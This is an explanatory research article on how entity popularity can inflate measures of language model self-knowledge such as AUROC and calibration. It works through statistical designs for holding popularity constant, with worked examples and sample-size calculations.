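# Controlling for entity popularity when measuring language model self-knowledge

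## How popularity can pass for self-knowledge

A language model's self-knowledge is its ability to tell which questions it answers correctly. Researchers usually test it by asking the model many factual questions, recording its confidence in each answer, and checking whether the right answers got more confidence than the wrong ones. But models tend to be both more accurate and more confident about famous people, places and works than about obscure ones, so confidence and correctness can rise together simply because both increase with fame. Controlling for entity popularity means comparing questions about equally well-known subjects to see whether confidence is still higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

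PopQA is a dataset of questions about entities (people, places, works and so on) that vary widely in popularity, meaning how well known they are. One of its questions is "What is George Rankin's occupation?", and the accepted answer is "politician". That answer is also correct for Barack Obama, who is much more popular. Almost any current model will get Obama right and give its answer a probability close to 1. For Rankin, it may guess a profession, possibly the right one, or it may abstain, which covers both replying "I don't know" and passing the question to someone else.

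"Confidence" here means any score used as a measure of the model's certainty. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) sorted these scores into five groups: the probability a model gives to a sequence of words, the confidence level it states when asked, the probability of the word "Yes" when the prompt asks whether it knows, agreement among repeated samples, and the output of a probe, here a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be correct. They found probes the most reliable. For question answering, they ran the comparison on PopQA with probes that saw only the question, and they left the relation between popularity and confidence to future work. A probe that reads the activations for "George Rankin" may therefore have learned to detect little more than the rarity of the name.

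### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction but uses the psychologists' term for discrimination, sensitivity. Each property can occur without the other. A model that reports 95% confidence on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. A model that is right half the time and reports 50% on everything is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all.

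Much of the literature treats calibration as the test of self-knowledge. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, and equated calibration with whether models "know what they know". It plotted accuracy against stated confidence, and against how often the most common answer appeared when a model was asked the same question 100 times. Accuracy rose with both measures, although the models consistently overstated their confidence. A rising curve is a sign of discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the model is distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or only easy questions from hard ones.

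The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also interprets it as this probability. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, a model can overstate its confidence on every answer without lowering its score, as long as the order stays the same.

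A model abstains when its confidence falls below a cut-off, so which questions it skips depends on the cut-off as well as on how its confidence ranks them. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unattempted and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35%, yet they had similar F-scores of 38.4 and 35.0. The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect a cautious cut-off and be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

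### Why fame lifts accuracy and confidence together

The common cause is exposure, the number of times an entity or fact occurs in a model's training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it, and reported evidence that the link is causal.

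Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed the process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training OLMo, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a fortieth government of Mars. After each passage, the log probability of the correct words in related test sentences rose sharply, then fell as training continued on other text. Each further exposure raised it again, and although the model partly forgot each gain, a fact that recurs often enough ends up with a high probability.

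A model gives the correct answer when it assigns that answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The same probability is one of the standard confidence scores, so accuracy and confidence can rise and fall together without any separate self-assessment. Exposure also shifts preferences among candidate answers. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), continued training on 50 pairs of invented people moved a model's later preference in the direction of the more frequent exposure, for every combination of model and random seed.

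The usual measure of an entity's popularity is its Wikipedia page views, a choice that dates from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions cover 16 relationship types, such as occupation, place of birth and director. The paper used the monthly page views of each question's subject as a proxy, possibly an imperfect one, for how often people discuss it on the web. Page views were easy to collect, whereas counting mentions in a training corpus takes heavy computation and is impossible when the corpus isn't public. The correlation between log page views and correctness was roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model. The same GPT-3 model correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular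 subjects.

These figures are historical. Obscurity now has little effect on whether a strong model has stored a fact, but a considerable effect on whether it can recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and two directions. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed.

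The pattern extends beyond Wikipedia entities. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. Those two variables accounted for 60% of the variance in quality. On the confidence side, *SpanUQ* (2026) reports that in unselected biographical data the uncertainty estimated from a model's samples is about three times higher for obscure subjects than for famous ones.

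Not every model is more accurate about more popular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three popularity groups by precision (the share of a model's statements that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference facts it produces). Both rose with popularity for DeepSeek V3.2 and hardly changed for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT-5.4, recall rose with popularity from 0.34 to 0.47, while precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. If a model's statements about popular subjects are slightly less reliable, confidence that rises with popularity will rank them in the wrong order. How much popularity can inflate a score therefore has to be measured for each model and each kind of task.

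### The familiarity heuristic

A model using the familiarity heuristic judges that it has an answer because the entity in the question is familiar, without checking whether it knows the particular fact. For the two questions about occupations, the heuristic gives high confidence for Obama and low confidence for Rankin, just as a careful self-assessment would.

Judging whether a model knows an answer by the subject's popularity leads to overconfidence when the subject is famous but the fact is obscure. For example, SimpleQA includes a question about the exact date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. The same heuristic leads to too little confidence when a question is about the one fact a model has reliably stored about an obscure person. Errors on famous subjects are too common to ignore. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that one class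 of wrong answers becomes more common as page views increase, just as correct answers do.

The idea comes from research on human memory. *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) reports experiments in which people practised multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each one, they quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to compute it. This feeling of knowing at first seemed to follow actual knowledge, but when the experimenters separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw parts of them, it followed exposure to the parts. Familiar numbers were enough to produce the feeling, even when the person didn't have the product in memory.

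Some evidence suggests that language models have a comparable mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, and found directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for entities it did not know. Recognising an entity is different from having a particular fact about it available, so a mechanism of this kind could lead a model to abstain without determining whether it has the fact.

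Not all models use this mechanism, though. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse in Qwen3-1.7B. That model attempts an answer by default and refuses only in a special case, apparently triggered by signs that a question concerns events after the end of its training data. All 147 refusals in the analysis were of this kind. Such a model may abstain for reasons that have little to do with an entity's popularity.

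Li and Shi (2026) provide more direct behavioural evidence in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models about 4,685 entities and credited recognition only when a response contained a specific fact that the model could not have guessed. In a separate test, models had to choose which of two entities they recognised better. A model's resulting ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel recognised each name, but at about 0 with that model's own measured recognition. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it covers only entities the model demonstrably knows, which leaves less variation to track. Still, the rankings from three vendors' models agreed with one another (about 0.9) more than any of them agreed with measured recognition. We would expect this if models answer "which do you know better?" by reporting which is more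 famous.

### The arithmetic of a pooled score

How much can such a heuristic earn on the standard test? Sort the questions into popularity tiers, groups whose entities have similar popularity. Every pair that AUROC counts joins a correct answer from some tier *s* to a wrong answer from some tier *t*. Let *w(s,t)* be the share of all correct–wrong pairs that are of this kind, and *A(s,t)* the probability that the correct answer in such a pair has the higher confidence, with ties again counting half. Then

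$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{s,t} w(s,t)\,A(s,t), \qquad w(s,t) = \frac{n_s^{+}\, n_t^{-}}{N^{+} N^{-}}$$

Here $n_s^{+}$ is the number of correct answers in tier *s*, $n_t^{-}$ is the number of wrong answers in tier *t*, and $N^{+}$ and $N^{-}$ are the totals over all tiers. The formula is exact because it only groups the pairs before averaging them. Within-tier AUROC uses only the pairs with *s* = *t*.

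A model might answer 80 of 100 popular questions correctly, but only 20 of 100 obscure ones. Its confidence might depend only on the popularity tier, with one fixed value for every popular question and a lower fixed value for every obscure one. Its 100 correct and 100 wrong answers then form 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | *w(s,t)* | *A(s,t)* |
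|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | popular | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| popular | obscure | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 0.64 | 1 |
| obscure | popular | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0.04 | 0 |
| obscure | obscure | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

Within a tier every pair is a tie, so those pairs (0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 of the total) contribute half their weight. A correct popular answer always beats a wrong obscure one. A correct obscure answer always loses to a wrong popular one. The pooled AUROC is

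$$0.64 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.80$$

while the within-tier AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. For comparison, the training method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* brought its models to about 0.75. The questions there were different, and the comparison is no verdict on that method. It does show how little a number of this size establishes by itself.

Suppose next that the model gains some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones among equally famous subjects, and within-tier AUROC rises to 0.65. If every popular question still gets more confidence than every obscure one, the pooled AUROC becomes 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.65 = 0.848. Within-tier AUROC has risen by 0.15, but the published pooled figure has risen by less than 0.05. Even perfect discrimination within both tiers would raise the pooled figure only to 0.96, because the 4% of pairs that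 match a correct obscure answer with a wrong popular one would still be ranked in the wrong order.

Suppose a second model has the same accuracy as the first in each tier, but its confidence does not depend on fame. If its confidence is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 80% of the time, whichever tiers the two come from, its pooled and within-tier AUROCs are both 0.80. The pooled score therefore cannot distinguish this model from the first, whose confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones only through fame.

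How much popularity inflates AUROC depends on the accuracy gap between tiers. If two tiers of equal size have accuracies of *p* and 1 − *p*, with *p* above one half, confidence that depends only on the tier gives a pooled AUROC of exactly *p*. That is 0.80 for accuracies of 80% and 20%, and 0.60 for 60% and 40%. The recall rates that Calderon and colleagues found for Gemini-3-Pro, 84.6% and 63.3%, would give about 0.64 with equal tiers, so a score of 0.80 on such a test would require confidence to separate correct from incorrect answers by something other than tier. Popularity alone might produce that score with the older models, or on a question set that mixes celebrities with unknown people.

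A well-calibrated model can still have this problem. If the model in the example reports 80% confidence on every popular question and 20% on every obscure one, it is perfectly calibrated. Its pooled AUROC and calibration curve would both look good, even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on popular subjects. Detecting this requires estimating discrimination within popularity tiers, which has statistical difficulties of its own.

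### A useful cue and a disputed inference

The heuristic is useful. If the model in the example abstains on every obscure question, its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 50% to 80%, and it avoids 80 errors but loses 20 correct answers. Mallen and colleagues used the same cue outside the model. Their system looked up a passage of text only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set for each relationship type using separate questions. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best non-adaptive method, and this approach could halve the cost of using GPT-3. The rule used no information about the model's state on the question at hand.

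There is less agreement about what a high score shows. If a model's confidence follows fame, that confidence predicts which of its answers are correct better than chance, which meets the definition of self-knowledge in a limited sense. People rely on familiar cues too. But the claim that a model knows what it knows normally suggests that it can judge its knowledge of individual facts, and page views alone would give the same score of 0.80. Liu and colleagues find the literature divided on whether language models monitor their own knowledge in this sense, with some studies reporting behaviour that resembles it and others concluding that models' confidence judgements are still far from effective.

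Signals other than popularity can also pass for self-knowledge. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the percentages the models stated before training, and 0.73 after training. On medical topics held out of the training, one model's confidence correlated more strongly with how concentrated its answers were on a single option (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high even where it reliably picked the same wrong option. Holding popularity constant would not remove this signal, so even a good score within a popularity tier needs careful interpretation.

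Which reading is correct matters when the mix of questions changes. If the model in the example gets only obscure questions, perhaps from a user researching minor politicians, its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.5 even though the model has not changed. A model that could distinguish the individual facts it knows from those it does not would keep most of its score.

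## Ways to hold popularity constant

A model has a remaining signal, one that popularity does not explain, if its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones among equally well-known subjects. Designs that test for this signal differ in how closely they match subjects on popularity and in which other cues they leave uncontrolled.

### Comparing answers within tiers

The most direct design is within-tier AUROC, which pairs right and wrong answers only inside the same popularity tier. If tier *s* has $n_s^{+}$ right answers, $n_s^{-}$ wrong ones and an AUROC of *A(s,s)*, then

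$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_s n_s^{+} n_s^{-}\, A(s,s)}{\sum_s n_s^{+} n_s^{-}}$$

The design assumes that subjects in the same tier are equally popular for practical purposes.

Medical statisticians met the same problem earlier, because a diagnostic reading can depend on a patient's age or hospital as well as on disease. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) estimates the probability that a random patient with the disease has a higher reading than a random person without it, when both have the same value of a nuisance variable such as age. If right answers take the place of patients with the disease, wrong answers the place of people without it, and popularity the place of age, this is within-tier AUROC with different weights. Their estimator weights each tier by its number of right answers, while the formula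 above weights it by its number of pairs.

The two weightings can differ widely. If three tiers of 200 questions have 190, 100 and 10 right answers, weighting by right answers gives the most popular tier 63% of the total weight, while weighting by pairs of one right and one wrong answer gives it 14%. If the remaining signal is equally strong in every tier, the choice affects only the precision of the estimate. Otherwise, two researchers could get different within-tier scores from the same data, so a published score needs its weights stated.

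### Wide tiers leak popularity

*Beyond Questions* ranked entities by how many statements Wikidata holds about each. It cut the ranking into three tiers of exponentially growing size, because a few entities are famous and most are obscure. It then drew 200 entities from each tier and compared precision and recall across the tiers. Three tiers are enough for a rough comparison of accuracy but too few for measuring the signal that remains once popularity is held constant.

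The reason is that popularity still varies inside a tier. Suppose that accuracy rises in a straight line from 20% for the least popular subject to 80% for the most popular, and that confidence follows the popularity ranking exactly, with no other information in it. If mean accuracy in a tier is *m*, and accuracy rises by *b* from the bottom of the tier to the top, the AUROC inside that tier is

$$0.5 + \frac{b}{12\,m(1-m)}$$

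Cutting the questions into equal tiers and combining them by pairs gives these scores:

| Number of tiers | Within-tier AUROC from popularity alone |
|---|---|
| 1 (no control) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 |

With three tiers, a model whose confidence depends only on popularity still gets a within-tier AUROC of 0.57, which a careless reader would mistake for a small but real remaining signal. Researchers can easily check for this by recomputing the within-tier AUROC with page views in place of confidence. If page views alone score 0.57, an AUROC of 0.57 for confidence is no evidence of a signal beyond popularity.

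### How many questions a tier needs

Narrower tiers leak less, but each contains fewer answers. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of its sampling error. Written for an AUROC of θ, with $n^{+}$ right and $n^{-}$ wrong answers, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n^{+}-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n^{-}-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n^{+}\,n^{-}}}$$

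$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

*Q*₁ approximates the chance that two random right answers both outrank a random wrong one, and *Q*₂ the chance that one random right answer outranks two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil recommended these approximations mainly for areas of 0.8 or more, so at lower values the approximations are best used for planning.

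At an AUROC of 0.60, *Q*₁ is 0.429, *Q*₂ is 0.45 and θ² is 0.36. For a tier with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the numerator is 0.24 + 99 × 0.069 + 99 × 0.09, or about 15.9. Dividing by the 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.040. A tier with 10 right and 190 wrong answers has a numerator of about 17.9 but only 1,900 pairs, so its standard error is 0.097.

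| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.097 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.43 to 0.77 |

Only the balanced tier can distinguish a score of 0.60 from chance. An obscure tier in which the model is right 5% of the time would need nearly 1,200 questions to reach the same precision. Very obscure and very famous tiers are therefore often uninformative, however well the model knows itself, and a finding of "no signal among obscure entities" may mean only that the model gave ten right answers. Real tiers can be this lopsided. In the LLaMA-3-8B data of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 94% of the answers in the group with the fewest page views were wrong and unconnected with what the model had learned about the subject, so at most 6% can have been right.

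Marking errors distort results most in tiers with few correct answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) found that an automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. A more lenient rule helped, but it wrongly accepted 1.4% of responses. In a tier with 10 correct answers and 190 wrong ones, a marker that accepted 1.4% of the wrong answers would count two or three of them as correct.

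The same approach can be used to plan sample sizes. A study needs about 100 right and 100 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining signal with a one-sided 5% test if the true AUROC is 0.60, and about 410 of each if it is 0.55. Detecting the difference between a model that scores 0.65 and one that scores 0.60 takes about 775 right and 775 wrong answers per model when the two models answer separate sets of questions.

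Using the same cases for both scores can reduce this number. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) describes a correction for the correlation between two areas measured on the same patients. The correction also applies to two confidence scores from one model, such as its answer probability and its stated percentage. It does not apply directly to scores from two models, because the models may get different questions wrong, whereas a patient's disease status is the same under both tests.

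All these figures assume independent answers. Five questions about one politician are not independent, because the model may know that person well, or confuse them with a namesake, and then all five answers are right or wrong together. Janes and colleagues advise resampling whole clusters, as they did with hearing tests on newborns, where two ears belong to one child. For language models, the cluster is the entity. The researcher draws entities at random with replacement, keeps all the questions about each one drawn, and recomputes the within-tier AUROC. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Resampling single questions treats 40 people with five questions each as 200 independent observations, and usually produces an interval that is too narrow.

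### Matched pairs

Matched pairs are tiers made as narrow as possible. For each wrong answer, the researcher looks for a right answer about a subject with nearly the same page views, for example within 10%, and checks which answer has the higher confidence. The share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence estimates the same quantity as within-tier AUROC, with very little leakage.

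Matching reduces precision. With *m* separate pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/m}$, or 0.049 for 100 pairs at $\theta = 0.60$. Comparing all 100 right answers with all 100 wrong ones gave 0.040 from the same number of answers. Matching also changes which questions count. Most right answers about celebrities and most wrong answers about unknown people have no match, so the pairs come mainly from the middle of the popularity range. The result describes self-knowledge in that range and might not hold for very popular or very obscure people.

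Janes and Pepe show in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* that computing an ordinary AUROC on the whole matched set can give a biased result, so the analysis still has to adjust for the matching variable. The pooled AUROC can even understate the signal. Suppose that half the answers in each of two equal-sized popularity tiers are right, that confidence has a within-tier AUROC of 0.65, and that every popular question gets more confidence than every obscure one. Half of all right–wrong pairs then straddle the tiers, and the right answer has the higher confidence in exactly half of those. The pooled AUROC is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.575. Comparing each right answer only with the wrong answer it was matched to avoids this bias.

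Popularity is only one of the cues that can distinguish two names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compared well-known athletes with invented ones in a family of Polish language models. The names were matched roughly for length, but the invented ones split into more tokens, the words or pieces of words in which models read text. Token count alone separated known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 for two of the models and 0.61 for the other two. That is as large as many remaining signals would be, so the researchers reported it as a baseline and controlled for it. The names of two real people with equal page views can also differ in token count, and a probe could learn to detect names with fewer tokens.

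### Regression and partial correlation

Tiers and pairs discard information, and a regression keeps all of it. The usual version predicts whether an answer is correct from its confidence *c* and the popularity *p* of its subject:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha + \beta c + \gamma \log p$$

If β is clearly above zero, confidence predicts correctness among equally popular subjects. Partial correlation does a similar job with three ordinary correlations:

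$$r_{cy\cdot p} = \frac{r_{cy} - r_{cp}\,r_{yp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cp}^2)(1-r_{yp}^2)}}$$

If confidence correlates with correctness at 0.5 and with log page views at 0.6, and log page views correlate with correctness at 0.4, then the partial correlation between confidence and correctness, controlling for log page views, is 0.26 / 0.73, or about 0.35. Popularity would account for part of the relation between confidence and correctness, but far from all of it.

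Both formulas assume straight-line relationships with popularity. If accuracy is flat across obscure subjects and climbs steeply only among well-known ones, a straight line fits badly, and a confidence score that follows the true curve will seem to predict accuracy beyond what popularity explains, even if it only tracks popularity. Fitting a curve, or giving each popularity tier its own constant, reduces the problem.

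Accuracy may even fall as popularity rises. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped models' answers to multiple-choice questions by the popularity of the chosen option. Mean confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure choices to 0.03 for popular ones. A regression that included only the popularity of the question's subject would miss this pattern, because the chosen option can be more or less popular than the subject.

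Janes and colleagues also describe a compromise that produces an adjusted AUROC without dividing entities into tiers. Applied to language models, the researcher first fits how confidence varies with popularity among the wrong answers only. The researcher then uses this fit to estimate, for each right answer, the share of wrong answers at the same popularity that would have lower confidence. The adjusted AUROC is the average of these shares. Like any regression, the method assumes a shape for the relationship between confidence and popularity. Janes and colleagues treat whether a score improves a prediction that already uses the nuisance variable (here, popularity) as a separate question, and a confidence score could do well on one measure and modestly on the other.

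### Several questions about the same entity

Researchers can hold popularity constant without measuring it by asking several questions about each entity and comparing right and wrong answers only within the same entity. Napoleon is equally famous whether the question is about his birthplace or his schooling. Page views, exposure to the name and the length of the name are therefore the same for every answer being compared. Only entities with at least one right and one wrong answer contribute to the result.

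This design is demanding because any score assigned to an entity as a whole performs at chance. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) introduced KEEN, which estimates how much a model knows about an entity from its internal representation of the name. KEEN might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but its developers point out that it cannot predict that the model will be unable to name the military academy he attended. Every question about Napoleon gets the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the same-entity AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well KEEN ranks entities.

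Much of the work on entity recognition classifies whole entities as known or unknown. Ferrando and colleagues asked about the birthplace, birth date and teams of 7,487 sports players, then gave each player a single label. This suited their goal of finding a recognition mechanism, but it discards the variation between facts about the same player, which a same-entity test needs.

Comparing facts about the same entity holds popularity constant, but it can raise the score by letting the model use the kind of fact as a shortcut. Suppose a model gets 80% of occupations and 40% of birthplaces right, independently of each other, and its confidence depends only on the kind of fact and is higher for occupations. It gets the occupation right and the birthplace wrong for 48% of people, and the reverse for 8%. The same-entity AUROC is 48/56, or 0.86, although the model can't tell the occupations it knows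 from the ones it doesn't.

One remedy is to add a constant for each entity and each kind of fact to the regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}_{ir})}{1-P(\text{correct}_{ir})} = a_i + d_r + \beta c_{ir}$$

The term $a_i$ accounts for everything fixed about entity *i*, including its fame, and $d_r$ accounts for the average difficulty of questions about relation *r* (for example, place of birth). When there are only a few questions per entity, a conditional version of this regression is safer, because estimating hundreds of separate constants from so little data biases β.

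Comparing four answers achieves much the same without a statistical model. Suppose the language model is right about Anna's occupation but wrong about her birthplace, and wrong about Ben's occupation but right about his birthplace. If its confidence tracks the individual facts, then its confidence in the occupation minus its confidence in the birthplace should be larger for Anna than for Ben. This comparison cancels any general difference in confidence between Anna and Ben, or between occupations and birthplaces, as long as the two effects add.

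Comparing questions about the same entity holds exposure to the name constant, but exposure to each fact still varies. Nearly every article that mentions a footballer names his clubs, while few give his birthplace. For a local politician, the birthplace may be the fact that recurs. It is hard to decide whether to control for exposure to the fact as well.

### Popularity, difficulty and over-control

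A question about a popular person can be harder than one about an obscure person, so matching questions on popularity does not necessarily match them on difficulty. Popularity is external to the model being tested. Difficulty is also external if it means how often people or other models answer correctly. It can instead mean how often the tested model answers correctly, but matching on that is a mistake for most purposes.

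Matching questions on the model's success rate rules out comparing questions it usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 19 times out of 20 and another only once. A model with self-knowledge should be more confident about the first, but these two questions would never be matched. If the model gives the same answer every time, its success rate on each question is either 0% or 100%, so no right answer can be matched with a wrong one, and the matched questions can't be used to test self-knowledge.

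Controlling for a model's own success rate makes sense only when testing whether the model can evaluate an answer beyond knowing how reliable it is on the question. To test this, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, estimated Gemma 3 27B's success rate on each trivia question from 20 samples and added it to a regression that predicted which errors the model would correct on a second attempt. Activations recorded just after the first answer still improved the prediction.

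A milder form of the same problem affects every popularity control. Exposure makes a name familiar to the model, but it also teaches the model facts. Controlling for popularity therefore removes some of the model's real self-knowledge from the measurement, a problem statisticians call over-control.

Suppose a model recalls strongly stored facts 90% of the time, moderately stored facts 50% of the time and weakly stored facts 10% of the time. Half of the facts about popular subjects are strong and half are moderate, while half of those about obscure subjects are moderate and half are weak. The model's confidence exactly reflects the strength of each fact, not the fame of its subject. The AUROC is 0.80 when all the facts are pooled and 0.74 within each popularity tier. The 0.06 drop occurs because facts in the same tier differ less in strength, which leaves less for even an accurate monitor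 to detect, and not because the model relied on a familiarity heuristic.

Controlling for popularity removes some real self-knowledge from the score, and it removes more when the controlled variable is closer to the model's memory. Holding page views constant removes a little, holding constant the number of training documents that state the fact removes more, and holding the model's own success rate constant removes nearly all of it. It is therefore best to publish the pooled score, which includes everything that goes with popularity, alongside the within-tier score, which excludes it. The within-tier score is a cautious estimate only if the tiers are narrow enough, because popularity differences that remain within a tier raise the score, while the loss of real self-knowledge lowers it.

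### Mixed difficulty in human experiments

Psychologists have measured how much a mixture of easy and hard items inflates people's apparent self-knowledge. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people saw two brief displays of striped patches, chose the display that contained a patch of higher contrast, and rated their confidence. The experiment continually adjusted the contrast to keep each person's accuracy at about 71%. Rahnev and Fleming computed each person's score from that person's most frequent contrast level alone, then from three neighbouring levels, then from all levels.

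Task accuracy hardly differed between the three analyses. All five measures of self-knowledge were higher with all levels together than with only one. AUROC, which psychologists call type 2 AUC when it is applied to a person's own right and wrong answers, rose by 0.034. The rise was larger for people who had seen a wider range of contrasts, and it remained when the researchers equalised the number of trials.

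Their explanation follows the same arithmetic as popularity tiers. If half the trials show no contrast difference, so that people guess, and the other half show an obvious one, overall accuracy is 75%. Someone who reports low confidence on every trial with no difference and high confidence on every trial with an obvious one gets an AUROC of 0.83, even if they can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

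Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single difficulty level or, failing that, analysing each level separately and averaging the results. They doubt that a simple regression on the amount of variation would remove the whole effect. The rise of 0.034 doesn't indicate how large the problem is in language models, because the experiment kept contrast within a fairly narrow band around each person's threshold. Question sets that range from Barack Obama to George Rankin are much closer to the imagined extreme.

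### What d′ and meta-d′ correct

Some studies of language models use measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer distinguishes two situations from how readily they say yes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asks a model a question in one context and asks in another whether it knows the answer, and then computes

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

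*H* is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says it knows the answer, *F* is the same share for wrongly answered questions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

The measure d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about what it knew matched its performance on 90.7% of questions, but it answered 92.7% correctly, so it would have done better by claiming to know everything. Its d′ of 0.68 was the lowest of the three proprietary models in the comparison.

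The measure does not correct for popularity. The earlier model gets 80% of popular questions and 20% of obscure ones right. If it claims to know the answer to every popular question and to no obscure one, its *H* is 0.8 and its *F* is 0.2, which gives a d′ of 1.68. The highest d′ that *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports for any model in that comparison, before or after training, is 1.02. Researchers can still hold popularity constant by computing d′ within tiers.

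Meta-d′ corrects for differences in task performance, since people who are better at a task tend to get higher scores for self-knowledge even if they monitor themselves no better. It is the task sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual sensitivity, d′, gives metacognitive efficiency, where a value of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answers. In the contrast experiment, this ratio rose by 0.18 when Rahnev and Fleming mixed the difficulty levels, so it does not protect against mixed popularity either. In a published correction, they added that noise in the confidence judgments had probably contributed to the rise in the efficiency measures, but not to the rise in AUROC or in meta-d′ itself.

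A more basic objection is that meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, such as "first display" or "second display", and an open-ended question like "What is George Rankin's occupation?" offers no such choice. Liu and colleagues also list this limit. Cacioli, who used the ratio in an earlier version of the same paper, explains that researchers who apply it to open-ended questions calculate both meta-d′ and d′ from a single table of correctness against confidence. The ratio then comes out near 1 almost automatically.

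Cacioli's replacement is the information that confidence carries about correctness, as a fraction of the total uncertainty about correctness:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

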